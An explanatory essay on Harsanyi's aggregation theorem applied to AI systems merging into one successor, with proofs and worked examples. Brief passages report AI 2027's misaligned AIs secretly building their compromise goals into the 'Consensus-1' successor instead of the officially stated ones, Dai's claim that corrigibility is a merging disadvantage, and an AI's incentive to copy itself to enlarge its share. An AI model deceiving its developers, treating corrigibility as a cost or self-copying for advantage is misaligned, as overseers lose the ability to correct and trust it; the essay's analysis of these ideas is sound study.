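# Harsanyi's aggregation theorem and the utility function of a merged AI

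## What would it mean for two AI systems to merge into one?

Merging is a proposed way for AI systems with different goals to stop competing. The systems, called predecessors, together build one new agent, called the successor, give it their resources, and leave it to pursue some combination of their goals. The idea developed in mailing-list and forum discussions from 2008 onwards. Most of the theory behind it comes from older work in economics, especially a 1955 theorem by John Harsanyi that relates a group's preferences to those of its members.

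### Trade or merge

In *trade or merge?*, a short message to a mailing list on advanced AI, Wei Dai (2008) started with two companies that want to cooperate. They can trade or merge, and both options have costs. Trading partners have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. A merger removes some of these costs but adds what economists call agency costs, which are what owners lose because their managers have their own aims.

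Dai suggested that two AIs also choose between trading and merging, but with different costs. They would merge by creating a third AI that tries to optimize a weighted average of their two utility functions (roughly, numerical scores for how much each AI wants each outcome), then transferring all their information and physical assets to it. Trade between AIs still has the usual transaction costs, but the merged AI has no agency costs because it has no private aims that could conflict with the agreed ones. Each original AI needs to check only once, during construction, that the new AI will optimize the agreed function. Dai thought this much easier than verifying what source code an existing AI is running, presumably because an existing AI can display one program and run another, while both parties can watch the new one being built from the start.

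He concluded from this that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a "singleton", a single agent with no rivals, which would maximize a weighted average of all the original utility functions. Minds that cannot merge but can rewrite themselves could get the same result by each adopting the combined function, provided somebody enforces and verifies the agreement. Dai noticed that a trusted third party could do the verifying while there are many groups, but that no third party is left once only two blocs remain.

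The message is a few paragraphs long and doesn't estimate any of the costs it compares. Its argument depends almost entirely on the predecessors being able to check, when they build the new mind, what it will optimize. If they can't, merging is probably more dangerous than trading, because they will have given everything away by the time they find out. They also still have to bargain over the weights, though only once instead of at every deal.

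Dai restated the idea in 2019 in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* and considered its implications. He thought AIs would probably coordinate more easily than humans and on a larger scale, and his main example was merging utility functions. The economist Robin Hanson had argued that humans should care mostly about whether future robots are law-abiding, because humans can live comfortably on what they own if robots keep the peace among themselves with the same laws that protect human property. Dai replied that AIs able to merge would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves, so working to preserve human laws for that purpose would likely be futile.

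He also drew a consequence for safety research. He used "corrigible" to describe an AI that allows a human to shut it down or change how it works. Such an AI seemingly could not merge with one that isn't corrigible, or that is corrigible in a different way. If merging is a competitive advantage, a safety method that prevents it puts the safe AI at a disadvantage. Both points depend on AIs being able to merge, and in particular on their having something like utility functions to combine, which is disputed.

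A more recent successor of this kind appears in *AI 2027*, a fictional but detailed forecast published in April 2025. By 2028 in its "race" ending, the leading American AI, Agent-5, and its Chinese counterpart are both misaligned, meaning that they don't have the goals their developers intended. In 2029 the two governments end an arms race with a treaty that the AIs proposed. Both countries replace their AIs with a "consensus" successor, Consensus-1, which is officially built to want America, China and everyone else to flourish. The two AIs design it together and, because neither wants to fight the other, make it a compromise between their own goals instead.

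A box in the online edition of *AI 2027* explains why such a swap could work between parties that don't trust each other. If one side breaks the deal when the replacement is 30 percent complete, it has to fight both the 30 percent of its own infrastructure that already runs the new AI and all of its adversary's infrastructure. Hidden datacenters don't help much, since the new AI would hunt for them. The box also says that designing a superintelligence to carry out a given compromise is "impossible today" and becomes easy only once people know how to steer such systems at all. Dai's message took that ability for granted.

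The scenario doesn't specify what Consensus-1 maximizes, which is the central question in the theory of merging. A note says that the Chinese AI's goals also have a place in the resulting world, but that the details were left out "because it didn't seem important".

Some joint projects resemble a merger without being one. In *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, an early-2026 scenario that varies the assumptions of *AI 2027*, three AIs also design a Consensus-1, but they continue to exist and keep their own goals. They agree to divide outer space, half to one of them and a quarter to each of the others, and the new AI enforces the division. This arrangement is closer to a treaty with very effective enforcement. In a full merger, the original AIs no longer exist to hold shares, so their goals can persist only as part of the successor's own preferences.

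### From preferences to numbers

In the phrase "a weighted average of their utility functions", a utility function is a summary of preferences among lotteries, where a lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. It doesn't measure happiness or any other quantity.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives a small example. A traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. That ranking doesn't tell us whether Bangkok is nearly as good as Cardiff or barely better than Amsterdam. So offer the traveller a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and vary the odds until the traveller no longer cares which one they get. Say this happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4. Give Amsterdam the number 0 and Cardiff the number 1. Bangkok then gets

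3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4.

The left-hand side is the lottery's expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. If the traveller had settled for a small chance of Cardiff, Bangkok's utility would have been close to 0.

So far the 3/4 describes only one indifference, but we can use the same numbers to predict the traveller's other choices. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) show why by substitution in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, using fruit instead of cities. Suppose the traveller is offered a coin toss between Bangkok and Amsterdam. The traveller is indifferent between Bangkok and a 3/4 chance of Cardiff (otherwise Amsterdam), so we can replace Bangkok with that lottery. The result is a 3/8 chance of Cardiff and otherwise Amsterdam, so the coin toss has a utility of 3/8, halfway between 3/4 and 0. Repeating this kind of swap reduces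 any lottery, however complicated, to a chance of the best outcome and otherwise the worst, and the traveller prefers whichever lottery gives the higher chance of the best outcome.

The swaps are legitimate only if the preferences hang together. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, showed in the 1940s that four conditions, or axioms, are enough:

- **Completeness:** given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. It never finds them simply incomparable.
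- **Transitivity:** if the agent finds a first lottery at least as good as a second, and the second at least as good as a third, then it finds the first at least as good as the third.
- **Independence:** if the agent prefers one lottery to another, then mixing the same chance of some third thing into both does not change which it prefers.
- **Continuity:** if one outcome is better than a second and the second better than a third, some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the one in the middle.

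An agent whose preferences obey all four is an expected-utility agent. It has a utility function, which assigns numbers to outcomes so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The agent need not calculate expected utilities or store the numbers.

None of the four axioms is beyond dispute. Completeness seems harmless when comparing investment portfolios, but much less so when comparing, in the encyclopedia's example, two more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty. The usual defence of transitivity is that an agent with circular preferences will pay a little for each swap around the circle and end up with what it started with, minus the money. Continuity seems wrong to many people when death is a possible outcome, because they think they would not risk their lives for ten dollars. Yet the same people will cross a street to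 pick up a ten-dollar bill, which carries a very small chance of death.

Independence has the best-known counterexample, due to the French economist Maurice Allais. In a draw from a hundred numbered tickets, most people would prefer $2,400 for certain to a gamble that pays $2,500 on 33 of the tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last one. If the prize on those same 66 tickets is changed to nothing in both options, the choice is between a 34 percent chance of $2,400 and a 33 percent chance of $2,500, and many of the same people switch to the larger prize. Under independence, making the same change to both options should not affect which one they prefer, so no utility function fits both choices.

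### A scale without a zero

Choosing 0 for Amsterdam and 1 for Cardiff was arbitrary. If we had chosen 1 and 5, Bangkok would get 4, which is three quarters of the way from 1 to 5, and every preference would stay the same. In general, if *u* is a utility function for some agent, then so is *au* + *b*, for any positive number *a* and any number *b*. Similarly, Celsius and Fahrenheit put zero in different places and use degrees of different sizes, but the warmer of two days is the same on both scales.

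Dai's "weighted average" and the "weighted sum" of the economics literature describe the same successor. A weighted sum multiplies each utility function by a fixed number, its weight, and adds the results. A weighted average is a weighted sum whose weights add up to 1. Dividing the weights of a weighted sum by their total makes it a weighted average, and this changes only the unit of the result.

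More importantly, the numbers cannot be compared between agents. Two travellers who share every preference in the example, including the 3/4, can have identical utility functions even if the cities range from terrible to wonderful for one and from bad to quite bad for the other. If two AIs both assign 0.4 to an outcome, it doesn't follow that they want it equally, or that they would lose equally if it didn't happen.

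### Efficiency, and an example with three outcomes

We can rule out some outcomes without comparing one party's utility with another's. An outcome is Pareto-efficient if no alternative makes one party better off without making another worse off. *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas*, from CORE Econ's free economics textbook, illustrates this with two farmers, Anil and Bala, who each choose a method of pest control. The four possible results give them (3, 3), (2, 2), (4, 1) and (1, 4), with Anil's payoff first. Both farmers do better with (3, 3) than with (2, 2), so (2, 2) is inefficient. The other three results are all efficient, including the two in which one farmer gets 4 and the other gets 1, because moving away from any of them makes at least one farmer worse off. Efficiency is a weak test and doesn't measure fairness. The textbook points out that a distribution of food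 that leaves some people starving can be efficient, as long as all the food is eaten by people who enjoy it.

The same graph works for merging AIs, with expected utilities on the axes. The feasible set contains all the combinations of expected utilities that the parties could obtain, and its Pareto-efficient points are the frontier. The mathematician John Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, drew two bargainers' options this way and noted how lotteries affect the set's shape. If two agreements are available, so is a lottery between them, and varying its probabilities traces the straight line between their two points. A set is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points, so a feasible set that includes every lottery over its outcomes is convex.

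One assumption hides in this. For a lottery to be a single point on the graph, both parties must attach the same probabilities to it. For now they do: they have a common prior, the same probabilities before any new evidence arrives. They also judge each lottery ex ante, before chance has settled anything. (Dai saw that beliefs could be a complication, and in a parenthesis for "nit-picking decision theorists" he proposed combining the two AIs' priors as well as their utilities.)

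Now take two predecessors and three outcomes, with the first party's utility written first:

| Outcome | First party | Second party |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 |

A could be a future run entirely for the first party's purposes, B one run entirely for the second's, and C a compromise in which they divide things up and lose something by doing so. Each party's scale runs from 0 for the worst of the three outcomes to 1 for the best. As in the traveller's example, the 0.4 means that each party is indifferent between having C for certain and a lottery with a 40 percent chance of its favourite outcome and a 60 percent chance of its least favourite.

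On the graph, A is at (1, 0), B is at (0, 1) and C is at (0.4, 0.4). If the parties can only choose A, B or C for certain, the feasible set is these three points. None of them is north-east of another, so all three are efficient. If the parties can also use lotteries, the feasible set becomes a thin triangle with A, B and C at its corners. The two utilities add up to 1 everywhere on the side from A to B, but only to 0.8 at C, so C lies between that side and the origin.

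## What does Harsanyi's theorem prove?

Harsanyi's theorem limits which utility functions a successor can have if it never goes against a preference its predecessors share. An example with three outcomes, A, B and C, shows how a reasonable-looking design can violate this condition.

Suppose the two predecessors build the successor to maximize the expected value of the smaller of their two utilities, so that it won't sacrifice one of them to the other. The smaller utility is 0 in A, 0 in B and 0.4 in C, so the successor ranks C above both A and B. Suppose it can also choose a fair coin toss between A and B. Whichever way the coin lands, one predecessor gets 1 and the other gets 0, so the smaller utility is certain to be 0, and the successor chooses C over the toss. But the toss gives each predecessor an expected utility of 0.5, while C gives each only 0.4, so both predecessors prefer the toss.

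The theorem implies that if the successor is itself an expected-utility agent, its utility function must be a weighted sum, so no cleverer formula can protect the worse-off party without this defect.

### The theorem in four parts

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, was writing about a society and its members. Later authors often replace society with a social planner or a moral observer, and in a merger the successor has that role. The theorem assumes that every predecessor is an expected-utility agent and that the successor is one too. It also assumes a Pareto condition, and the conclusion gets stronger as that condition does. The economist John Weymark worked through the versions in a 1991 book chapter, which Pivato, in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, condensed into a single theorem. Its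 first three parts are:

| Condition | What the successor must do | Resulting utility function |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto indifference | Be indifferent between two lotteries whenever every predecessor is | A weighted sum of the predecessors' utilities plus a constant; weights can be negative |
| Semistrong Pareto | Find one lottery at least as good as another whenever every predecessor does | The same, with no negative weights |
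| Strong Pareto | Satisfy semistrong Pareto, and also strictly prefer the first lottery if at least one predecessor does | The same, with all weights positive |

The constant doesn't affect any choice. The converse also holds. If all the weights are positive, anything that raises one party's expected utility without lowering another's also raises the sum.

The fourth part is about whether the weights are unique. They are, up to a common factor, if the predecessors have what Weymark called independent prospects. This means that for each predecessor there is a pair of lotteries that it ranks one above the other while all the others are indifferent. (A common factor changes only the unit.)

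A, B and C pass this test. A lottery with a 60 percent chance of A and a 40 percent chance of B gives the two parties expected utilities of 0.6 and 0.4, while C gives them 0.4 each. The first party therefore prefers the lottery to C, and the second is indifferent. If the two chances are swapped, the second party prefers the lottery and the first is indifferent.

If we remove C, the test fails. With only A and B available, any change that helps one party hurts the other by the same amount, each measured on its own scale. A successor that gives the first party 51 percent of the weight then has the same preferences as one that gives it 99 percent, since both prefer A. Bargaining over weights within that range would not change what the successor does.

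### A proof for two predecessors

Coulhon and Mongin gave a short proof of the first part in *Social Choice Theory in the Case of Von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities* (1989). We can follow the proof for two predecessors on the graph from the previous example. Here *u*₁(*L*) and *u*₂(*L*) are the expected utilities that the predecessors get from a lottery *L*, and *U*(*L*) is the successor's.

The first step uses Pareto indifference. If two lotteries give the first predecessor the same expected utility, and also give the second predecessor the same expected utility, then both predecessors are indifferent between them. The successor must be indifferent too. So *U*(*L*) depends only on the pair of numbers *u*₁(*L*) and *u*₂(*L*), and we can write

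*U*(*L*) = *F*(*u*₁(*L*), *u*₂(*L*)),

where *F* is some function on the feasible set. So far *F* could have any shape. It could be the smaller of the two numbers, or their product.

The second step uses the assumption that all three agents maximize expected utility. Take any two lotteries *L* and *M*, and let *N* be the lottery that gives *L* with probability *p* and *M* otherwise. Then

*u*₁(*N*) = *p* *u*₁(*L*) + (1 − *p*) *u*₁(*M*),

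and the same equation holds for *u*₂ and for *U*. On the graph, *N* is on the straight line between *L* and *M*. If *p* is 1/2, it is at the midpoint, and the value of *F* there is halfway between its values at the two ends. In general, if we draw *F* as a height above the graph, then the height changes at a constant rate along every straight line. This already excludes the smaller of the two numbers and the product on a feasible set like the thin triangle, since both of them curve or bend along the side from A to B.

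The last step is to show that such a surface is a flat plane. Choose three points of the feasible set that are not all on one line. Exactly one plane passes through the three heights above them. *F* agrees with this plane at the corners of the triangle, so it agrees along the sides, and therefore everywhere inside, because every inside point is on a line from a corner to the opposite side. For a feasible point outside the triangle, draw a line from that point into the inside. *F* and the plane agree on the stretch within the triangle, and both change at a constant rate along the whole line, so they agree at the outside point as well. The equation of a plane is *F*(*x*, *y*) = *ax* + *by* + *c*, which gives

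*U*(*L*) = *a* *u*₁(*L*) + *b* *u*₂(*L*) + *c*.

If all the feasible points are on one line, many planes fit them, so the weights are not unique. With more than two predecessors, the same argument works in more dimensions.

Hänni (2023), in *Harsányi's Utilitarian Theorem*, adapted a 1992 proof by the economist Peter Hammond to give a different proof that makes the theorem's meaning clearer. Suppose there are finitely many outcomes, so that each utility function is a list of numbers. We can split the successor's list into a weighted sum of the predecessors' lists and a constant, plus a remainder at right angles to all of these. Start with the lottery that gives every outcome the same probability. If we shift its probabilities very slightly in the direction of the remainder, they still add up to 1 and no predecessor's expected utility changes, because the remainder is at right angles to the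 constant and to the predecessors' lists. But the successor's expected utility does change, unless the remainder is zero. Pareto indifference rules out that change, so the remainder must be zero.

The remainder is the part of the merged AI's utility function that cannot be traced to its predecessors. Dai's argument for merging relied on the merged AI having no aims of its own. Pareto indifference states that requirement precisely, and if the merged AI is an expected-utility agent that satisfies it, its utility function must be a weighted sum of its predecessors' utility functions.

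### Where the signs come from

A successor without private aims can still be hostile. As Hänni noted, an agent that maximizes minus the sum of everyone's utilities satisfies Pareto indifference. It is indifferent between two options whenever all its predecessors are, but when they all prefer one option, it prefers the other.

The successor that was supposed to protect the worse-off party is an agent of this kind, at least when A, B and C are the only outcomes. It assigns them 0, 0 and 0.4. The plane through those three heights is

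*U* = 2 − 2*u*₁ − 2*u*₂,

which is 0 at A and B, and 2 − 0.8 − 0.8 = 0.4 at C. So its preferences are the same as those of an agent that wants the parties' combined utility to be as low as possible. Pareto indifference doesn't catch the problem, because no two different lotteries over A, B and C give the parties the same pair of expected utilities. There are no shared indifferences to respect.

Suppose there is a fourth outcome, D, a division of the future with smaller losses that gives each party 0.5. Both parties are then indifferent between D and the fair toss between A and B, but the successor assigns 0.5 to D and 0 to the toss. It now violates even the weakest condition in the table, and no plane fits its four values.

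When the parties have independent prospects, the stronger conditions directly determine the signs of *a* and *b*. Moving from C to the lottery that gives A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4 raises the first party's expected utility by 0.2 and doesn't change the second party's, so it changes the successor's by 0.2*a*. Under semistrong Pareto this change can't be negative, so *a* is at least zero. Under strong Pareto the change must be positive, so *a* is positive. The same argument with the parties' roles swapped gives the same results for *b*.

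Without independent prospects, there may be no comparison that isolates one party, so the proof needs more geometry. De Meyer and Mongin (1995), in *A note on affine aggregation*, considered every move from one lottery to another and recorded how much each agent gains or loses. A Pareto condition excludes some combinations of gains and losses, such as those where every predecessor gains and the successor loses. The possible combinations and the excluded ones are two sets that don't overlap, and a flat boundary fits between them. The slope of that boundary gives weights with the right signs.

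Their proof also settled a disagreement about whether strong Pareto makes the weights positive. Harsanyi apparently believed in 1955 that it does, but Coulhon and Mongin thought this was false when one individual's utility function can be written in terms of the others'. Positive weights always exist under strong Pareto, though in those cases weights that aren't all positive also work. If two predecessors have the same utility function, for instance, weights of 1 and 1 describe the same successor as weights of 3 and −1.

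Weak Pareto looks like a more modest condition. It requires the successor to strictly prefer one lottery to another whenever every predecessor does. On its own, this can guarantee almost nothing. De Meyer and Mongin gave an example in which two individuals want exactly opposite things. Because they never share a strict preference, the condition never applies, and the successor can pursue something neither of them cares about. To exclude such cases, De Meyer and Mongin also required minimal agreement, which means that everybody ranks at least one pair of lotteries the same way. With this added requirement, the weights are nonnegative and not all zero.

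One of the weights can still be zero. A successor that serves only the first party satisfies weak Pareto, because it prefers any option that both parties prefer. The second party would probably not hand over its resources on those terms, so strong Pareto seems the better condition for a voluntary merger.

### Why the utilities add up

The philosopher John Broome commented that the additive structure of utilitarianism "arises from the mathematics, in a not very intuitive fashion". Gustafsson and Kowalczyk replied with an argument that needs hardly any mathematics. In their example, a planner divides fruit between Ann, who likes apples, and Bob, who likes strawberries. For both of them, a banana is the best possible fruit and a coconut the worst. The planner rates outcomes on a scale from 0, when both get coconuts, to 1, when both get bananas. The question is what rating, *x*, the planner should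 give to the outcome where Ann gets an apple and Bob gets a strawberry.

A planner compares two coin tosses. In the first, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, and tails gives each a coconut. In the second, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry. In the first toss they win or lose together, while in the second exactly one of them wins. But in either toss, Ann has an even chance of an apple or a coconut, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut. Each finds the two tosses equally good, so by the Pareto condition the planner must as well.

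The first toss is worth *x*/2 to the planner. The second is worth half the value of "apple for Ann, coconut for Bob" plus half the value of "coconut for Ann, strawberry for Bob". Therefore *x* is the sum of the values of those two outcomes, and in each outcome only one person has anything better than a coconut.

What remains is to find the two values. While Bob has a coconut for certain, the planner has to go along with Ann's preferences. If Ann's utility for an apple is 0.6, she is indifferent between an apple and a 60 percent chance of a banana (otherwise a coconut), so the planner is indifferent too. "Apple for Ann, coconut for Bob" is then worth 0.6 times whatever the planner assigns to "banana for Ann, coconut for Bob". That last number is Ann's weight. Bob's case works the same way, and the result is

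*x* = (Ann's weight × Ann's utility) + (Bob's weight × Bob's utility).

Someone who cares about equality would object to the argument at this point. They might prefer the first toss, because Ann and Bob are then sure to fare alike. The successor that looks only at the smaller utility also prefers the first toss, because the smaller utility has some chance of being positive under that toss and none under the second. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk mention several philosophers who accept the Pareto condition when outcomes are certain but reject it for uncertain prospects.

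That position is a serious one in ethics, but it has less force in a merger, where the predecessors are designing an agent to serve themselves. If one of them minded unequal results, its utility function would already reflect this, so it wouldn't be indifferent between the two tosses.

The fruit argument is less general than the proof with the plane. It requires outcomes that can be combined freely, so that Ann can have any fruit whatever Bob has. Two AIs that want the same resources may not have such outcomes. Among A, B and C, for example, no outcome gives both parties their best result and none gives both their worst, but the proof with the plane still works.

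### Harsanyi's proof and its repairs

The aggregation theorem was one of several arguments that Harsanyi made for utilitarianism. In another, an impartial observer chooses from behind what philosophers now call a veil of ignorance. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, quotes Harsanyi as saying that the aggregation theorem reveals less about the nature of morality than the observer argument does, but that its philosophical assumptions are "almost trivial". The economist Amartya Sen disputed that the theorem supports utilitarianism at all. In 1955 Harsanyi used Pareto indifference and suggested the strong condition only in a footnote.

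Coulhon and Mongin call Harsanyi's proof faulty in their abstract. In the body of the paper, they say that the 1955 argument "lacked definiteness" and that the specific mistake they could identify was in the version he published in 1977. One step in that version, about negative multiples, works only if the function has first been shifted to be zero at the origin. The philosopher Michael Resnik had also noticed in 1983 that Harsanyi seemed to assume the existence of an alternative with special properties.

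Harsanyi's proof tacitly assumed independent prospects, according to *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (d'Aspremont and Mongin, 2008). Zoltan Domotor in 1979 and Kim Border in 1981 showed that the theorem holds without that assumption. Border then published a short proof in *More on Harsanyi's Utilitarian Cardinal Welfare Theorem* (1985). Like De Meyer and Mongin's proof, it separates two sets with a flat boundary.

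None of this casts doubt on the result. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, list thirteen papers from 1979 to 2005 that extend or vary it. They also point out that Harsanyi left open how large the weights should be.

### Mennen's version for an AI

Around 2013, Alex Mennen's LessWrong post *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* restated the theorem for an AI that acts on behalf of many people. CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that a powerful AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Such an AI has to combine many people's preferences into one utility function. Mennen told the many readers who disliked adding up utilities that they had "better learn to like it".

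He replaced Pareto indifference with two axioms that he thought harder to reject. The first is weak Pareto, which requires the AI to prefer one option to another whenever every person does. The second is De Meyer and Mongin's minimal agreement, which requires at least one pair of options that everyone ranks the same way. He still assumed that the people and the AI are all expected-utility agents.

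Mennen then showed that his axioms imply Harsanyi's. Suppose everyone finds two options equally good, but the AI prefers the second. By the minimal-agreement axiom, there is also a pair of options, call them the treat and the penalty, such that everyone prefers the treat. If we mix a small chance of the treat into the first option and an equal chance of the penalty into the second, everyone strictly prefers the first mixture, so the AI must as well, however small the chance is. But if the AI preferred the second option, then by continuity it would still prefer the second mixture when the chance was small enough. So it can't prefer the second option, and by the same reasoning it can't prefer the first.

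Pareto indifference bars the AI from having a preference of its own between two options when nobody else cares which is chosen. Mennen conceded that such a preference does no harm if it only breaks ties. But if it appears in the AI's utility function, it has some definite strength, and in some cases it will outweigh a small benefit to everybody.

He applied the same reasoning to equality. He argued that people are averse to risk and that their utility functions already account for this. Adding an extra term for equality to the AI's utility function could lead it to make a choice "that humanity unanimously disagrees with".

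A commenter objected that a possible bad result isn't decisive by itself, and that we should weigh how likely it is and how bad it would be against the drawbacks of adding up utilities. Mennen replied that anyone with an AI that violated the unanimity axiom would be tempted to add a rule that it should take the option that is best in expectation for everyone, if there is one. The rule looks like a pure improvement, but an AI with only that rule added would no longer be an expected-utility agent.

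The earlier example supports his point. If the successor that looks at the smaller utility also follows the rule, it will accept the fair toss between A and B over C, but it will still rank C above both A and B. An expected-utility agent can't have these preferences, because it never ranks a toss between two outcomes above both of them. The designer therefore has to give up the concern for the smaller utility, unanimity, or expected utility. Mennen took the axioms of expected utility to be necessary for any rational agent, so he saw no real choice. A reader who doubts those axioms can reject expected utility. Another commenter similarly said that the right response to someone who dislikes a theorem's conclusion is to ask which premise they reject.

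The same commenter noticed a missing premise, which Mennen then added to the post. The theorem applies to a fixed set of individuals with fixed preferences. If an AI instead served whoever existed, people would have an incentive to create, destroy or modify others to tilt the sum in their favour. An AI that expects to merge has a similar incentive to copy itself if its share depends on how many copies exist when the deal is made.

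### The assumptions

- Each predecessor is an expected-utility agent.
- The successor is an expected-utility agent too. (A related geometric result reaches weighted sums without this assumption, by starting from efficiency.)
- The successor agrees with its predecessors whenever they agree with one another. This covers lotteries as well as certain outcomes, and the predecessors judge the lotteries ex ante.
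- All of them attach the same probabilities to each lottery.
- The set of predecessors and their preferences are fixed in advance.

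## Why can every efficient successor be described as maximizing a weighted sum?

Harsanyi's theorem applies only to a successor that already has expected-utility preferences among lotteries. A second theorem assumes only that the feasible set is convex and that the successor makes an efficient choice, by whatever method. Every efficient point in the set then maximizes some weighted sum of the predecessors' expected utilities, with no negative weights.

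### Weights on a quarter circle

Suppose two AIs have one unit of resources to divide. Their successor will use each AI's share for that AI's purposes, and each AI values its share at the square root of its size. Half of the resources is then worth about 0.71 to either AI, which is more than an even chance of getting everything (0.5). If the first AI's share is *s*, the utilities are

*u*₁ = √*s* and *u*₂ = √(1 − *s*),

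so *u*₁² + *u*₂² = 1. On the graph, the possible divisions form a quarter of a circle with radius 1 around the origin. The successor could also waste some of the resources, so the points inside the quarter circle are feasible too, and the feasible set is convex.

Now suppose the successor gives 36 percent to the first AI and 64 percent to the second, which puts it at (0.6, 0.8). To find weights that fit this choice, we draw the line that just touches the circle there. This line is at right angles to the radius, so its equation is

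3*u*₁ + 4*u*₂ = 5.

The rest of the feasible set lies below the line, so (0.6, 0.8) maximizes the weighted sum with a weight of 3 on the first AI's utility and 4 on the second's. The sum is 5 at that point, about 4.95 for an equal division, 4 if the second AI gets everything and 3 if the first does.

The weights work as an exchange rate between the two AIs' utilities. Close to (0.6, 0.8), raising the first AI's utility by 0.01 lowers the second's by about 0.0075, and with weights of 3 to 4 the gain and the loss cancel. But the successor need not have used any weights, since the same ones would fit if it had picked this division at random.

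### The proof

Take any efficient point P in a convex feasible set. The points that both parties strictly prefer to P fill the quadrant above it and to its right. None of these points is feasible, because P is efficient. So the feasible set and the quadrant are two convex sets that don't overlap, and a straight line always fits between two such sets. (De Meyer and Mongin used the same fact to find the signs in Harsanyi's theorem.)

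The line has to pass through P, because P is in the feasible set and the quadrant comes arbitrarily close to P. Its equation has the form

*w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ = *c*,

and we can choose the signs so that the left-hand side is at least *c* in the quadrant and at most *c* in the feasible set. At P it is exactly *c*. No feasible point has a higher weighted sum, so P is a maximizer.

Neither weight can be negative. If *w*₁ were negative, moving far enough right within the quadrant would bring the sum below *c*, but the sum is at least *c* everywhere in the quadrant. The same argument works for *w*₂, moving up instead. The weights also can't both be zero, because the equation then wouldn't describe a line.

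A line that touches the feasible set without cutting into it is called a supporting line. With three or more parties, it becomes a flat surface. If P lies on a straight stretch of the frontier, the same line supports the whole stretch, and P ties with every other point on it. The result depends on the feasible set being convex. If the parties can't use lotteries, then C from the earlier example, at (0.4, 0.4), is efficient but maximizes no weighted sum.

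Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, proved a version of this theorem for a machine that acts for two parties over many time steps. The machine follows a policy, a complete rule for how to act after any history of observations. They assumed the machine can choose randomly among policies at the start, with any probabilities, and then keep to the chosen one. Like lotteries over outcomes, these mixtures make the feasible set convex. In their setting, the set is a polygon for two parties and a polytope, its higher-dimensional equivalent, for more. They call this result the Polytope Lemma.

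### When a weight is zero

The converse holds if both weights are positive, even without convexity. A point that maximizes the weighted sum must be efficient, because any change that helped one party without hurting the other would raise the sum.

A successor that maximizes a weighted sum can be inefficient if one of the weights is zero. Suppose the first AI has no use for more than half of the resources, and a successor has weights of 1 for the first AI and 0 for the second. Once the successor has given the first AI half, its weighted sum is the same whether it gives the rest to the second AI or destroys it. On the graph, the supporting line is vertical and runs along the right-hand edge of the feasible set. Every point on that edge maximizes the sum, but only the top one is efficient.

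Critch and Russell's lemma states that a policy is Pareto-optimal if and only if it maximizes a weighted sum with nonnegative weights, but the "if" half can fail when a weight is zero. Treutlein corrected this in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, noting that nonnegative weights guarantee only weak Pareto optimality, meaning that no alternative is better for everyone, while strictly positive weights guarantee strong Pareto optimality.

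Requiring positive weights would fix the lemma, because its feasible set has flat sides and sharp corners. If a vertical line supports an efficient corner, the next side slopes away at an angle, so we can tilt the line slightly to make both weights positive and still support the corner. We can't do this on the quarter circle at (1, 0), where the first AI gets everything. That point is efficient, but only a vertical line supports it. Even with weights of 100 to 1, the successor gives the second AI about a ten-thousandth of the resources. So if we allow curved frontiers, no single condition on the weights picks out exactly the efficient points, because nonnegative weights include some inefficient points and positive weights exclude some efficient ones.

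Positive weights don't protect a party from very bad results, either. A commenter on LessWrong gave an example with ten values that also works with two parties. Suppose the options are (100, 0), (99.99, 50) and (99.98, 45). The first two are efficient, but the third isn't, because both parties do better under the second. Yet most people would choose the third over the first, which leaves one party with nothing so that the other can gain 0.02. A successor that gives the first party more than 5,000 times the weight of the second picks the first option. The commenter concluded that a procedure guaranteed to be efficient can be worse than one that isn't.

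### How much each theorem assumes

In their abstract, Critch and Russell credit Harsanyi with showing that an efficient policy maximizes a fixed weighted sum when the parties have a common prior. That is the supporting-line theorem, which many writers conflate with Harsanyi's theorem. Diffractor distinguishes them in *Unifying Bargaining Notions (2/2)*, first stating Harsanyi's theorem and then introducing the claim about the frontier as "closely related".

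Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the successor has preferences over all lotteries, including ones it will never face, and that it agrees with its predecessors whenever they agree with each other. One set of weights then fits all of its preferences. The supporting-line theorem assumes only a single efficient choice from one convex set. The successor need not be able to rank the options it didn't choose, and the weights fit only that one choice.

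The successor that looks only at the smaller of the two utilities shows that a successor can choose efficiently and still violate Harsanyi's condition. On the quarter circle it divides the resources equally, which is efficient and maximizes the weighted sum with weights of 1 to 1. But it violates Harsanyi's condition, as it did with A, B and C, because it would rather waste most of the resources and give each AI 0.4 than toss a coin for everything, which both AIs prefer. Its choice is still efficient because an equal division without waste is available and is better than both of those options.

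### The case for adopting weights

Some writers take the supporting-line theorem as a reason to build, or become, an agent that maximizes a weighted sum. Stiennon (2013), in *A fungibility theorem*, considered a person torn between several values, such as their own welfare, their family's welfare and the survival of civilization. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem gives this person no reason to change, because it describes agents who obey its axioms and this person doesn't. But if the person's policy for the rest of their life maximizes no weighted sum of their values, the supporting-line theorem implies that some other policy would serve at least one value better and none worse. Applied to a merger, the argument is that a successor whose policy maximizes no weighted sum of its predecessors' utilities could have served one predecessor better without serving the other worse.

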